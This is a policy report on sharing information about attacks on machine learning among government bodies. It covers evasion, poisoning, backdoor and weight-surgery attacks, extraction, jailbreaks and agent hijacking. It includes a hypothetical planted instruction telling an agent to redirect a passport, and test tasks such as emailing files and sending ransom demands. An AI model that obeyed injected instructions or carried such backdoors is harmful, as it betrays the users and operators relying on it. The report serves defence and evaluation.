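# Sharing information on attacks against machine learning systems among intelligence agencies, foreign ministries and national laboratories

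## What is adversarial machine learning, and which government bodies know about it?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program, called a model, learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Governments use models to match faces, sort images, flag suspicious network traffic and answer the public's questions. Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of making a model misbehave or reveal data or details of how it works, and of defending against such attacks. The attacks exploit the way a model learns from data, so they can succeed even when nobody has broken into the computer and its software has no conventional faults.

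Intelligence agencies, foreign ministries and national laboratories each hold part of what governments know about attacks on machine learning systems. A national laboratory is a large public research centre, such as Sandia in the United States, which a Honeywell subsidiary runs for the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration. An intelligence agency may learn that a hostile service is trying out a method of attack, a laboratory can work out whether the method works, and a ministry may be running the system it targets.

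### The attacks, and when they strike

A machine learning model has two main stages, training and deployment. In training, developers show the model examples and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples. In deployment, the finished model processes new inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by these stages, by the attacker's aim, and by what the attacker controls and knows.

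In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model produces a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to see. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can use calculus to work out, for every pixel of an image, which direction of change would increase the model's error, and then move each pixel slightly in that direction. In the Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the simplest versions, the altered image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original image, L is the model's error on it, ∇ₓL lists how steeply that error rises with each pixel, and ε is the size of the step. An attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs has to find the direction by trial and error, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

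The government case in their taxonomy involves much cruder attacks. Several state workforce agencies checked identities with face recognition from a company called ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, showed pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes (synthetic footage of a real person) to claim unemployment benefits under COVID relief. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of these attacks required calculating the model's gradients. Researchers who studied a commercial detector of phishing pages found similarly simple methods. Among 4,600 samples that had left the detector uncertain, they found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

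Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes some of the training examples, or alters the model's parameters directly, and the flaw remains in the finished model. Poisoning can make the model worse overall or change its output on a few chosen cases. Public examples from government are mostly laboratory work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a talk by a Sandia scientist that has the same short title as the NIST document, draws on Sandia's experiments with label flipping, in which the attacker gives some training examples the wrong label, such as marking a defective part as sound. Label flipping can lower a model's accuracy without anyone detecting it.

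A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally in deployment until a trigger activates the backdoor. *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a 2022 Sandia position paper by Wendt, describes a well-known demonstration. Researchers added a small mark, such as a yellow rectangle, to pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. A model trained on them was likely to misclassify a stop sign that carried the mark.

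An attacker who can access the finished model does not need the training data. Kegelmeyer describes "weight surgery", the direct editing of a network's parameters, on a face-recognition network. The edited network was still 99.35% accurate overall, but it misidentified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time, so his face was in effect the trigger. A border agency that bought such a model and tested it in the usual way would see the high overall accuracy, and would discover the misidentification only if a tester happened to try that face.

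In an extraction attack, the attacker uses a deployed model's answers to recover its training data or copy its behaviour. To recover an image, the attacker can start with plain grey, change it step by step and keep the changes that raise the model's confidence in the chosen class. Kegelmeyer applies this to an imagined military system that tells friend from foe. If the system reports its confidence in every class, such as 0.7 for an enemy tank and 0.1 for an enemy truck, an attacker can use those numbers to recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. Reporting only "enemy tank" blocks this method, but the operator then cannot tell a confident classification from one that gives 0.4 to the tank and 0.2 to a bus full of schoolchildren.

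Jailbreaks target deployed generative models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots. The attacker is a user who words a request so that the model does what its safeguards are meant to refuse. In one published method, the user draws a forbidden word with typed characters, and a chatbot that censors the plain word responds to the drawing. Any public chatbot that a government runs is exposed to such attempts, including America.gov. That federal portal, which opened on 29 September 2026, answers questions about public services with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

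In agent hijacking, the user may be innocent. An agent is a program that takes in information and carries out its own steps towards a goal that someone has set. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read in deployment, such as a web page or an attachment. The attack relies on a language model receiving its operator's orders and outside text in a single stream. The American portal is due to add transactions such as passport renewal. If an agent handled the paperwork, an outsider could try to hijack it by hiding an instruction in a supporting letter to post the new passport to another address.

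### One subject, several vocabularies

People who want to exchange findings on these attacks first have to reconcile their terms. Kegelmeyer, at Sandia, sorts attacks under the verbs subvert, evade, reveal and apply, while Wendt, writing a year earlier at the same laboratory, uses evasion, subversion, theft and misuse. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of a unit at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, describes security as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

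| Attack | Stage | NIST code | Kegelmeyer's verb at Sandia | NSA's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | NISTAML.022 | evade | doing the wrong thing |
| Poisoning | Training | NISTAML.013 (data) | subvert | learning the wrong thing |
| Backdoor | Planted in training, triggered in deployment | NISTAML.023 | subvert | learning the wrong thing |
| Extraction | Deployment | NISTAML.031 (model), .038 (data) | reveal | revealing the wrong thing |
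| Jailbreak | Deployment | NISTAML.018 (prompt injection) | no separate verb | doing the wrong thing |
| Agent hijacking | Deployment | NISTAML.015 (indirect prompt injection) | no separate verb | doing the wrong thing |

"Misuse" is the term most likely to cause confusion. Wendt uses it to mean using machine learning as a weapon, with deepfakes as the main example. Vassilev and colleagues use it to mean getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model, as in a jailbreak. Two offices could therefore both report a rise in misuse while describing unrelated events.

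The NIST codes offer a way round this, since an analyst can put one in a message whatever the house style. The taxonomy's authors also come from a wider range of organisations than those of the other schemes: NIST, the American and British government institutes that test AI, Northeastern University and Cisco. Its use is voluntary, and the codes are not quite settled, as NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has a June 2025 notice about an error on the page where the list of codes begins.

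The name of the NSA unit reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which American agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is now the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* calls the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

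### How the subject reached the intelligence agencies

At least publicly, adversarial machine learning reached the US intelligence agencies as a question of quality control. In 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, held a workshop on analytic products that machines generate from many sources, and participants raised concerns about the quality of these products. ODNI then paid for a second workshop, which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the US government, held in Berkeley on 11 and 12 December 2018. The National Academies gave this workshop two topics: how to judge the accuracy of such products, and what to do when an opponent manipulates the inputs.

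Casola and Ali (2019), in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*, the published proceedings, record the opening remarks of ODNI's David Isaacson. He spoke about deepfakes, Congress's attention to them, and a volume of digital information too large for the agencies' staff to vet. The programme also covered attacks on the models themselves, with a talk on how to get around defences against evasion. The two concerns have stayed mixed since then, and the ID.me case, in which deepfakes were used for evasion, shows why they are hard to separate strictly.

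The planning committee came from universities, companies and MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. Nobody on it came from a national laboratory or the State Department. Yet Sandia, a national laboratory, had been working on the problem for years. Kegelmeyer has had funding for it since 2013, and since 2014 has spent a tenth of his time "engaging" the US government on the topic. This part-time work by one scientist is a limited link between the laboratory and the rest of the government, but it predated the workshop.

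### What each kind of body can see

Kegelmeyer calls most of the early research on evasion unrealistic because it assumed that the attacker knew every internal parameter of the model and could change any pixel by any amount, provided that a person would not notice. He asks researchers to specify the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. Probably no single government body could specify all five and then test the result.

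Intelligence agencies are best placed to learn an attacker's goal and strategy, because they watch foreign services and collect their communications. NSA states on its public page that adversaries are "using and testing tools" against AI systems. As expected of an intelligence service, it names no adversary, tool or incident there, and outsiders cannot check the claim. Wendt wrote in 2022 that there was still little evidence of open attacks of most kinds, although he expected them to become common soon. Both statements may be right, since his paper is several years older than the current NSA page and NSA may be counting preparations that never became open attacks.

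The information an agency gets this way will often be incomplete. For example, it may learn that a foreign service is trying to fool a certain kind of image classifier, but not whether the attack works, on which models or how often.

Those are questions for a laboratory, whose scientists can rebuild the attack, run it against a copy of the model, count the successes and vary the conditions. They have to keep testing after someone proposes a defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite a team that tailored its attacks to 13 published defences and got past them all. The work also depends on access to the model and its training data. Kegelmeyer advises anyone who takes in a supplier's model to insist on the training data and a full view of the internals, and then to inspect the model, though he warns that tools for this are scarce. Laboratories don't see real attackers, however, so researchers working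 alone may refine gradient-based attacks while fraudsters use simple disguises such as wigs.

A foreign ministry can learn about partners and suppliers, and its own systems are also at risk. Consular staff abroad handle photographs and documents from people who may have strong reasons to deceive a model that checks them. Diplomats who deal with partner governments hear which firms those governments buy from. This knowledge is especially relevant to poisoning and backdoors, because a supplier can add malicious code to a model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations become more exposed as they build on models that others have trained. These points are inferred from the ministry's position and show only what it could notice, which may be nothing if it has no staff who recognise an attack on a model.

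In the United States, intelligence agencies, the foreign ministry and national laboratories overlap. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research belongs to the intelligence community, the group of agencies that ODNI coordinates. So does the Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which has elements inside national laboratories. A report on a hostile method may therefore reach an analyst at a laboratory but never reach a machine learning researcher there who lacks the clearance or the formal need to know. At the State Department, it may reach the bureau but not the people who run the visa systems. Some newer bodies deliberately span these categories, including TRAINS, a taskforce of agencies and laboratories chaired by CAISI, and Britain's joint Laboratory for AI Security Research.

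Some of the evidence also comes from outside the intelligence agencies, foreign ministries and national laboratories. The 80,000 attempts on the unemployment systems came to light because a contractor counted them, and the offices at risk were state workforce agencies.

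## What information would they share, and why is it harder to share than a software flaw?

ID.me's count of more than 80,000 attempts is an incident record, one of seven kinds of information that intelligence agencies, foreign ministries and national laboratories could usefully exchange. The table lists who would usually produce each kind, who could use it, and what an adversary could learn from it.

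| Information | Usual producer | Who could use it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of intent: a hostile service plans an attack or is trying one out | Intelligence agencies, sometimes diplomats | Laboratories choosing what to test; ministries choosing suppliers | The source, and how closely the agency watches the service |
| Incident record: what happened to a system, and when | The body or contractor that runs the system | Others with similar systems; agencies looking for the attacker | The system's failure, how its operator noticed, personal data |
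| Attack method | Laboratories and outside researchers | Testers and designers of defences | A recipe for the attack |
| Trigger or altered input | Laboratories, or operators who catch one | Operators, who can search for it or test with it | A ready-made attack; to its maker, news of its discovery |
| Suspect model or dataset | The body that bought or seized it | Laboratories | Private training data, trade secrets, the buyer's plans for it |
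| Test result | Laboratories and CAISI | Buyers, operators, and agencies judging whether a plot could work | Which systems are weak |
| Defence | Laboratories and suppliers | Operators | What an attacker has to get round |

A laboratory could share one discovery in several of these forms. If it found a face-recognition network at a border with a backdoor like the one triggered by Morgan Freeman's face, it could tell the border agency which face to test. The agency could run the test within minutes, but the advice would not help with another network that had a different trigger face. If the laboratory sent the network to another laboratory, scientists there could search it for more backdoors, though they might also be able to extract photographs from its training data. A description of weight surgery would help every buyer of such networks ask for the right checks, but it would also teach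 the technique to anyone who read it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security competitions, shared the attacks from a three-week contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents. Each AI company that took part received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The British and American government institutes that test AI received everything. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, none of which had worked on any closed model. The paper gives only rough descriptions of the attacks that worked most widely.

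### How a model weakness differs from a software flaw

Researchers and vendors handle ordinary software flaws through a well-practised routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor writes a patch, and a public notice then lists the affected versions. Anyone who runs the program can check their version number against the list and install the update without understanding the flaw.

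In July 2022 two university centres, at Georgetown and Stanford, held a workshop with researchers, companies, lawyers and government officials on whether such routines would also work for AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions. The participants saw no need for a separate system. They thought the existing routines could probably be extended to many weaknesses in models, but they identified differences that make a notice harder to write and to act on.

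The lack of a patch may be the most serious of these. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's weakness generally comes from the interaction between its training data and the training algorithm, so there is no line to correct. The developer may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive, make it worse at its ordinary work and introduce new weaknesses. Owners will therefore often leave a vulnerable model running and try to limit the damage. The sender of a warning may have to offer advice instead of a patch. For AI agents, a CAISI notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists mitigations that include "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task.

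The workshop's participants disagreed about how long to keep a weakness secret when it has no patch. One thought it should stay secret for longer than usual, because publication would invite attacks that nobody could stop. Another replied that the usual period of secrecy is justified only because it gives the vendor time to write a patch, and that if no patch is coming, users should hear about the weakness soon so that they can protect themselves. The workshop did not settle the matter. The problem is less acute among government bodies, since an agency can warn a ministry in confidence, but it returns when the ministry has to warn a contractor.

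A second difference is that an attack on a model succeeds only some of the time. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Capabilities* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), from a working group of US defence and intelligence bodies, cites research in which simple changes to the training procedure made earlier examples of an attack useless, and in which some classes of image were easier to attack than others. The group therefore wanted statistics from randomly chosen cases, with the same "attack budget" each time, such as the same share of poisoned training data. By that standard, a single example, such as a photograph of one misread stop sign, is weak evidence.

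An attack that has worked once can fail when someone repeats it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition. Those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time, but not always. If an attack works exactly half the time, an office that tries it three times has a one in eight chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then wrongly conclude that its system is safe.

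Agencies would also need to know whether an attack transfers, meaning that an attack developed on one model also works on another. Shipp and colleagues thought this especially important for governments, because outsiders often cannot obtain their models. An attacker would have to practise on a substitute, and a laboratory without access to a ministry's model would have to test on one too. In 2020 the working group could only ask for measurements of transfer, but the competition has since produced some, at least for agent hijacking. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

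If this pattern holds elsewhere, a warning from the owner of a robust model should worry everyone, while a warning from the owner of a weak one may matter only to people with similarly weak models. Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, however, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to induce.

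An attack may also fail to transfer between copies of nominally the same model. Musser and colleagues point out that some organisations retrain their models continually and others fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on local examples. If an agency takes three months to clear a report for release, the model described in the report may no longer exist.

It can even be unclear whether an attack has happened. Sunglasses make face recognition harder, but people also wear them for ordinary reasons. Musser and colleagues use this example to show how difficult it is to separate an attack from normal behaviour. Two consulates could therefore see the same number of people in sunglasses and report very different numbers of attacks.

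Some of the workshop's complaints are now out of date. Participants from government and industry wanted to exchange information regularly but said they had no network for doing so. MITRE opened one for AI incidents in September 2024. The workshop also urged governments to provide places to test models as well as write standards, and CAISI now runs such tests. Gray Swan held its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and these rounds give researchers newer attacks on newer models. These efforts have not produced a reliable patch for a model.

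### What CVE, ATLAS and STIX can carry

Intelligence agencies, foreign ministries and national laboratories could build on several existing computer security formats, each of which can carry part of the information they would need to share.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a weakness in a machine learning model, an extraction attack that helped senders get past Proofpoint's spam filter. The list now includes prompt injection in some products. For example, a record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, covers GitLab, a platform for storing code, and lists the affected versions, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. A recipient can check the version number and update, as with any other software flaw.

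That works because GitLab is a program with numbered versions. CVE is much less useful for a weakness in a model itself. OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, and it generally issues no identifier for problems on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). A ministry that uses an OpenAI model over the internet could therefore be exposed to a weakness that never appears on the CVE list. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE should generally cover applications and not models. It considers tampered parameters and poisoned datasets to be supply-chain security problems, and susceptibility to evasion to be a statistical property that application designers must allow for. NVIDIA has an interest in a narrow rule, since a broader one would mean more entries against vendors. But members of a CVE working group on AI also told the CVE Board that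 most problems arise in applications.

Under this division, a backdoored face-recognition network would probably get no CVE identifier, although a laboratory should report such a network to a border agency. The CVE Program may also have little capacity for new kinds of entry. Participants at a July 2026 conference reported sharply higher workloads, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

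ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is better suited to describing methods. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. That version also introduced a field for how much evidence supports each technique, in which "feasible" means someone has made it work in a research setting. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that updates now come out monthly. An intelligence agency could use an ATLAS entry to tell a laboratory which technique a hostile service is practising, without writing its own technical description. The laboratory could not learn from the entry how often the technique works on a given ministry's model, because the evidence field applies to the technique in general.

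STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a machine-readable format for threat reports. It divides a report into linked objects, such as an attacker, a technique and a file. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, describe how MITRE based its AI incident reports on STIX 2.1. They recommend recording the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. MITRE also publishes ATLAS in STIX, so a report can link directly to an ATLAS technique.

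Software that receives a STIX report can search automatically for an exact match, such as the digital fingerprint of a backdoored model file. This search is fast, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so a fine-tuned copy would escape it even if the backdoor still worked. Similarly, an attacker who learns that defenders are looking for a yellow rectangle as the trigger can switch to an orange one. STIX's confidence field records how sure the author is that the report is correct, not how often the attack works. The format permits extra fields, so agencies and laboratories could agree to add the success rate, the number of attempts and the exact model version, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a success.

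According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident to its incident-sharing scheme, and a community of trusted contributors receives the data in anonymised form. Anonymity encourages victims to report, but it may hide whether the target was a bank or an embassy, which an intelligence analyst would want to know when trying to work out the attacker's aim.

### A finding that others can use

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a MITRE body, planned to produce AI vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, illustrates well what such a report needs.

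The testers used AgentDojo, open-source software from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office suite, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task from a user, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting the attacks already in AgentDojo.

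CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, to guard against attacks that work only on the tasks used to design them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A ministry given only the 11% figure would have thought the agent fairly safe.

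The testers also reported five of the attacker's tasks separately because the harm varied so much. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but far more often on some tasks than others. Downloading and running a malicious script was among the easier tasks, and it can enable many further attacks.

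When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all of the attacks would have worked at least once. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing, and a recipient needs the results for each task to find out which.

The percentages are out of date because Anthropic has replaced the model several times. In the later competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. That figure includes every failed idea from every participant, while the 81% is for one polished attack, so the difference between them does not measure progress. The report's method is still more useful than its figures because the report names the model version and the tasks, separates development from testing, and comes with software that others can run.

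The software is particularly useful to foreign partners because CAISI is not a neutral tester. One of its aims, according to slides from NIST (2026), is to shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also cites its earlier finding that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, are easier to hijack than leading American ones. A diplomat who passes on this finding should expect the partner government to want to check it.

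CAISI has since built a system that searches for attacks automatically and measures how much effort it takes to find one that works. This measure may be more informative to an intelligence agency than a success rate, because analysts can compare the effort with what they know of a hostile service's staff and computers.

### A suspect model and three offices

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the bodies could gain by combining their information. A national laboratory has a test for backdoors that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A foreign ministry wants to buy a model that checks visa documents, and the test flags it.

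The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are, and it can be far lower than the test's 90% detection rate. Suppose that 1% of such models have one. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 9 of the 10 with backdoors and about 50 of the 990 without, so 9 of roughly 59 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor. In general, if p is the probability of a backdoor before the test, the probability after a flag is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

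Now suppose an intelligence agency has a report that a hostile service is trying to plant backdoors in this supplier's models. Its analysts put the probability that this model has a backdoor at 20%. Among 1,000 models in that position, the test flags 180 of the 200 backdoored ones and 40 of the 800 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has a 180 in 220 chance, or about 82%, of being backdoored.

The ministry's embassy might know that the supplier hired a firm with ties to the same hostile service to label its training data. If such ties are three times as common for backdoored models as for clean ones, the odds of a backdoor before the test rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%, and a flag raises the probability to about 93%. Local knowledge can also lower the odds, for instance if the embassy knows that the supplier finished this model before the service had any contact with it.

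| Information in use | Before the test | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rate of backdoors | 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| With the agency's report | 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| With the ministry's knowledge as well | 43% | 93% | 7.3% |

If nobody combines the laboratory's test result with the agency's report, the ministry can end up with a backdoored model even though each office behaves sensibly. The laboratory knows that about five in six of its flags are false alarms, so it may queue the model for further study. The agency has a suspicion that is probably wrong for this model and may think it too weak to justify stopping a purchase. The ministry signs the contract because it has heard nothing definite.

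If the model passes the test, the probability of a backdoor falls from 20% to 2.6%. A ministry that saw only the agency's report might make the opposite mistake, cancelling the contract and offending a partner government over a suspicion that the laboratory's test result could have largely removed.

The calculation assumes that the evidence is independent. If the embassy and the agency heard about the supplier from the same informant, multiplying their evidence would count the informant's report twice. An analyst can avoid this only by knowing roughly where each report came from, which a tear line may leave out to protect the source. The 90% is also reliable only for backdoors like those the laboratory used to evaluate its test, and a hostile service may have a newer technique. An agency that learned the trigger itself could help far more, because the laboratory could try it on the model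 directly.

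## How do American intelligence agencies and national laboratories share findings now?

Several American arrangements bring intelligence agencies together with national laboratories or with other researchers who test machine learning models. The table compares what each one's founders promised with the output outsiders can check.

| Arrangement | Who leads it | Intelligence and laboratory members | What the founders promised | Known output |
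|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial AI Working Group, active in 2020 | No leader named | NSA's cybersecurity research laboratory, alongside military bodies | Joint problem-solving without duplicated work | A paper on research needs |
| TrojAI, begun in 2020 | IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies | IARPA and Sandia, with NIST, universities and companies | Ways to detect backdoored models | Public datasets, test results and a final report |
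| NSA's AI Security Center, announced in 2023 | NSA | NSA, with national laboratories as partners | Threat exchanges, advisories and standards | A list of threat categories and public guidance |
| TRAINS, formed in 2024 | CAISI | NSA and ten national laboratories, with other agencies | Joint tests and risk assessments | No finding named in NIST's accounts of it |

Cleared staff may exchange much more through classified channels, so the last column is a minimum.

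### The Adversarial AI Working Group

By 2020 several US defence and intelligence bodies had formed the Adversarial AI Working Group to cooperate on attacks against models and on defences. Shipp and colleagues, who described the group that year, came from NSA's Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and three Army bodies. None listed an Energy Department laboratory or the State Department as an employer, but the group may have had members who were not authors.

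The founders chose three topics. "AI Trusted Robustness" concerned the overlap between resistance to attack and other qualities that buyers want, such as reliability. "AI System Security" covered every stage from data collection to deployment, because most research covered only the model itself. "AI/ML Architecture Vulnerabilities" concerned how attacks differ between kinds of learning. For example, a model that learns what normal network traffic looks like is open to a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker makes the traffic slightly stranger each week until the model accepts malicious traffic as normal.

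The group also wanted to stop its members from duplicating one another's work, so it planned meetings where they could discover that projects with different aims relied on the same foundations. Shipp and colleagues noted that most defences that worked well for images and spam filters had limited success in protecting networks. Without such meetings, each agency might have learned this separately.

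The group's paper is a plan from its early days and reports no joint tests or exchanged findings. It is good evidence that these bodies wanted to share what they knew, but weak evidence that they did.

### TrojAI's blind tests for backdoors

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is part of ODNI and pays outside researchers to work on hard problems for the intelligence agencies. Its TrojAI programme on backdoors is the best-documented case of an intelligence body and a national laboratory working together on attacks against models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists teams from universities and companies that built detectors and separate teams that tested them. The testers came from NIST, Sandia, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software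 Engineering Institute.

The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it, which is the position of a ministry that buys a model to check visa documents. NIST ran the tests in rounds, each on one kind of model:

1. The testers trained many models for the round and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models with labels, so that the teams could develop their detectors, and kept the others on a server at NIST.
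3. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained software package.
4. The server ran the package on every hidden model, without an internet connection, and the detector returned a probability that the model had a backdoor.
5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It held back a further set of models to check whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the hidden ones through repeated attempts.

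Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models for these rounds, from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. NIST did not send the hidden models to the teams, because people might have found the backdoors by hand and the aim was an automatic test. A ministry with a sensitive model could use the same set-up, running a laboratory's detector on its own server instead of handing over the model.

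Most of the teams' detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis calculates statistics on a model's parameters, such as their average and spread, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast and does not require running the model, but it works best on small models and with many known examples. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a small pattern that pushes it towards the same answer when added to many different inputs. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models. It can fail if the trigger is large or variable, or if several triggers lead to the same answer.

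The programme's main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.0. The table covers five rounds for which the report has scores for both methods.

| Round | Models in the hidden test set | Weight analysis (one team) | Trigger inversion |
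|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steering through a simple game, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A harder version of the game, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The botnet result may matter most to an agency that defends networks. The models were meant to detect messages between hijacked computers and their controllers, and both methods had difficulty telling backdoored models from clean ones. This agrees with the working group's 2020 warning that defences often transfer poorly to network security.

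Results also varied a lot between teams using the same method. In three rounds on image classifiers between August 2020 and February 2021, Purdue University's trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while Indiana University's scored between 0.61 and 0.71. A laboratory that tells an agency it has checked a model by trigger inversion should say whose detector it used.

### What a detection score leaves out

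A buyer cannot judge from an AUC alone how much to worry about a flag. If a test gives only a yes or a no, its AUC is (1 + d − f)/2, where d is the share of backdoored models it catches and f is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. The invented test in the visa example, which catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%, would have an AUC of 0.925, as would a test that catches every backdoored model and wrongly flags 15% of the clean ones. If 1% of models have backdoors, a model flagged by the first test has a 15% chance of having one, and a model flagged by the second has about a 6% chance. A laboratory would have to share both error rates, as well as the AUC, before anyone could combine its result with an intelligence report.

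The detectors' own probabilities are not a safe substitute. The detector that produced the weight-analysis scores in the table was usually right but occasionally gave a wrong answer with great confidence. An analyst who used such a probability in the visa calculation could end up almost certain of something false.

The best scores also came from an easy version of the problem. In the April 2024 round on language models, several teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the hidden test set had only 12 models. In the models with backdoors, every trigger was a fixed string of text that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the four best detectors on 12 other models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case was roughly as bad as guessing. An unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker who can try many times, such as someone who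 can submit several visa applications.

In an earlier round on models that answer questions, less reliable triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05, which was more encouraging. Reese and colleagues are nevertheless pessimistic about today's large language models, for which they consider the traditional detection methods obsolete. They describe newer attacks in which the trigger is an idea or the context of a conversation.

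A model may learn a shortcut by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". They caused false alarms on clean models throughout the programme. This is a particular problem for an intelligence agency, because a detector can find a real weakness without showing that anyone planted it. A flag on a supplier's model is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless other information supports it.

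Once a test has found a backdoor, the owner may want to repair the model and keep using it. TrojAI added this problem in its second phase, which began in 2022, and scored repairs by "fidelity":

fidelity = (reduction in attack success ÷ attack success before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One method reached 0.94 on image classifiers, using 300 reference images. On language models, the best leaderboard score in December 2024 was about 0.52. No method could guarantee that it had removed the backdoor, so a laboratory that returns a repaired model should also warn that the backdoor may remain.

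### What TrojAI shared, and with whom

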